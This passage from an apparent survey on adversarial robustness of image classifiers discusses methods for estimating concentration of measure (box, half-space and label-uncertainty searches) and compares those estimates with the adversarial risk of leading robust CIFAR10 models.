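Searching over every possible set can give misleading results on a sample. Photographs in a sample usually lie further apart than an attacker may move them, so a set made up only of 5% of the sampled photographs would appear not to expand at all. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only among sets too simple to pick out individual photographs. They use unions of T balls for Euclidean distance, and everything outside T boxes for ℓ∞ distance, which limits the change to each pixel. They found that results for sets defined by a neural network did not carry over well to new images.

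For a fixed T and enough samples, the measured probabilities of all these sets and their expansions are close to the true ones. Enough balls and boxes can also approximate any set. So if T grows and the sample contains at least T⁴ images, the smallest measured expansion converges to the true minimum over all sets.

This assumes that the search finds the best set in the family, which is too hard to do exactly. For ℓ∞ distance, the paper uses a heuristic:

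1. Sort the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep a share q of them from the densest areas.
2. Group these images into T clusters and enclose each cluster in a box.
3. Enlarge every box by b on each side. Everything outside the enlarged boxes is the error region, so an attacker cannot move an image from inside an original box into it.
4. Adjust q until the error region has the required probability.

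A poor search can only make the data look more concentrated than they are. Any set it finds shows that a certain level of robustness is possible but does not rule out a higher level.

On CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, the search found an error region that contained 5.9% of the test images and expanded to contain 18.1%. Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their estimates with the performance of networks that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The CIFAR10 network had an error rate of 12.7% and an adversarial risk of 53%, while an error region with 14.2% of the images expanded to only 29%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the network had an adversarial risk of 10.7%, compared with an estimated minimum of 8.3%, which suggested that it was almost as robust as possible.

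### Half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned the conclusion about MNIST with a better search, which replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The expansion of a half-space is easy to calculate. A half-space contains all images x with w · x ≤ t, where w gives each pixel a weight. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to b can lower w · x by at most b‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The b-expansion is therefore the half-space w · x ≤ t + b‖w‖₁.

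A half-space expands slowly if the images' variation along the direction w is large relative to ‖w‖₁. The search starts from the principal components of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. It then tries versions of each direction that put more and more weight on a few pixels, which reduces ‖w‖₁ when the length of w is fixed.

The table compares the lowest adversarial risks that the two searches found on held-out images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

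| Data | Required error rate | Budget per pixel | Box search | Half-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the half-space contained 1.25% of the images, and its expansion contained 1.75%. The robust network had a similar error rate, but its adversarial risk was six times the 1.75% figure, so it was not close to the limit.

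Prescott and colleagues also tested both searches on vectors of 784 independent standard normal coordinates, for which they could calculate the exact answer. With a budget of 1, the best set with probability 5% expands to 26.0%. The half-space search gave 26.4% and the box search gave 89.8%.

Other shapes sometimes expand less than half-spaces. Under Euclidean distance on MNIST with a budget of 4.74, a union of 20 balls containing 1% of the images expanded to 10%, compared with 23% for a half-space found by an earlier method of Gilmer and colleagues. For CIFAR10 at 8/255, however, other shapes could hardly improve the estimate, because the minimum must lie between the required error rate of 5% and about 6.3%, apart from sampling error.

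These low figures partly reflect the small budget and do not show that photographs are unusual. Suppose the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image were independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. An error region that depended on just one of them would expand from 5% to 6.4% at 8/255. No error region of the same size could expand less, because Prescott and colleagues prove that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also holds for ℓ∞ distance. But a half-space in a random direction would expand from 5% to more than 99.9%. So even for independent pixels, the minimum is reached by a very favourable error region, which may be very different from the errors of a trained classifier.

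### Errors that classifiers actually make

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make the same objection using two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. When the required error rate is small, the set that expands most slowly is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, away from the other. A simple nearest-neighbour rule would label those inputs correctly, but a trained classifier is more likely to err near the boundary between the classes.

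They therefore consider only error regions in which people also find many images ambiguous. Let p be the share of people who choose an image's official label and p′ the share who choose the most popular alternative. The image's label uncertainty is

1 − p + p′.

If 90% of people agree that a picture shows a cat and 8% say that it shows a dog, the uncertainty is 0.18. It is 1 if the two labels are equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same wrong label. The human labels come from the CIFAR10H data set, which covers all 10,000 CIFAR10 test images.

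More than 80% of these images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that robust classifiers got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17. This requirement raised the estimated minimum adversarial risk from about 10% to 18% for an error rate of 8% and a budget of 8/255.

The 18% figure is less certain than the half-space estimates. It comes from a search over unions of boxes, and box searches had greatly overestimated concentration before. The same method gives about 9% for an error rate of 5%, so three more percentage points of ordinary error double the estimate. This may be partly because the search has trouble finding good regions that meet the extra requirement. The threshold of 0.17 also describes existing classifiers, and a better learning algorithm might make different errors.

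Another experiment suggests that ambiguous images account for little of the vulnerability. Zhang and Evans let a robust network skip the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%; skipping that many images could have raised it to at most 60.7%. The network had failed on roughly 85% of the skipped images, but those failures were only about 4% of its total.

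### Data in small, separate regions

The estimates so far take an error rate as given. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask instead which distributions allow a robust classifier to exist. They show that one can exist only if almost all the probability of at least one class lies in a set of very small volume. They call such a distribution "concentrated", but this property differs from concentration of measure, so "localised" is a clearer name.

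Their theorem covers inputs in the unit ball and an attacker who can move them by a Euclidean distance r. An input is safe only if it lies at least r inside the region where the classifier outputs that input's correct label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness r from such a region leaves at most (1 − r)ⁿ of its volume. For n = 3,072 and r = 0.01, this is less than one ten-trillionth. If the classifier's adversarial risk is at most δ, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set this small.

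A robust classifier exists if each class has its own region and almost none of the class's probability lies within 2r of the other classes' regions. Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region.

Pal and colleagues give an example with two classes on the unit sphere. In the first class, the distance from a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes perfectly. In high dimensions, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 along the sphere succeeds on 10% of the first class and almost none of the second. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound here, because the density of the first class is unbounded near P.

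This does not contradict the existence theorem for concentrated spaces, because the classifier makes no errors on unchanged inputs. The second class is still highly concentrated, so the theorem would apply within it if the classifier mislabelled even 1% of the inputs in that class.

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localised, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes, but they do not measure localisation directly. They also build a robust classifier for data near a few low-dimensional linear subspaces, but acknowledge that real data may not have this structure.

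### Comparison with the best current classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unchanged images correctly and 75.3% under attack. The table compares it with earlier models and with the estimated minimum for any classifier.

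| CIFAR10 at 8/255 | Error rate | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 12.7% | 53% |
| Best model cited by Zhang and Evans, 2021 | about 8% | 34% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel, 2026 | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| Minimum from concentration | 8% | about 10% |
| Minimum with label uncertainty | 8% | about 18% |
| Minimum from half-spaces | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The measured risks follow the corrupted-instance definition, so they are comparable with the estimates only if changes this small never alter the true label.

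Concentration explains little of the remaining vulnerability. Attacks add about 18 percentage points to the best model's ordinary error rate. Concentration is estimated to force an increase of only about 1 point at an error rate of 5% and 2 points at 8%, roughly a tenth of what attacks add. With the label-uncertainty requirement, the estimates rise to about 4 and 10 points, but even the larger increase leaves almost half of the attacks' effect unexplained. Stronger attacks could only increase the unexplained part.

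Accuracy under attack has risen from 47% to 75% since 2018, so the earlier models were far from any limit. Lower error rates should also allow greater robustness, but no robust model matches the 99.5% accuracy of the most accurate ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Concentration does not explain why training for robustness has reduced accuracy.

On harder tasks, the average robust model in Bunzel's analysis correctly classifies 32% of attacked images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 47% from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the budget is 4/255. None of the three estimation studies covers these data sets, so they do not show how much of this vulnerability could be due to concentration.

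### From an error region to a classifier

An error region that expands slowly does not provide a usable classifier, because a learner would still have to label every input outside the region correctly. Prescott and colleagues note that such a classifier may not be learnable. The estimates therefore cannot show whether learners lack data, computation or the right algorithm, which are the explanations Bubeck and colleagues considered.

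The estimates also do not show how hard it is to find adversarial examples. They assume an attacker with unlimited computation, and the evasion theorem does not cover images because their pixels are not independent. The adversarial risk measured for the leaderboard models is the success rate of practical attacks. Even for the best model, these attacks find errors near about a quarter of CIFAR10 images, although concentration does not make most of these errors unavoidable.
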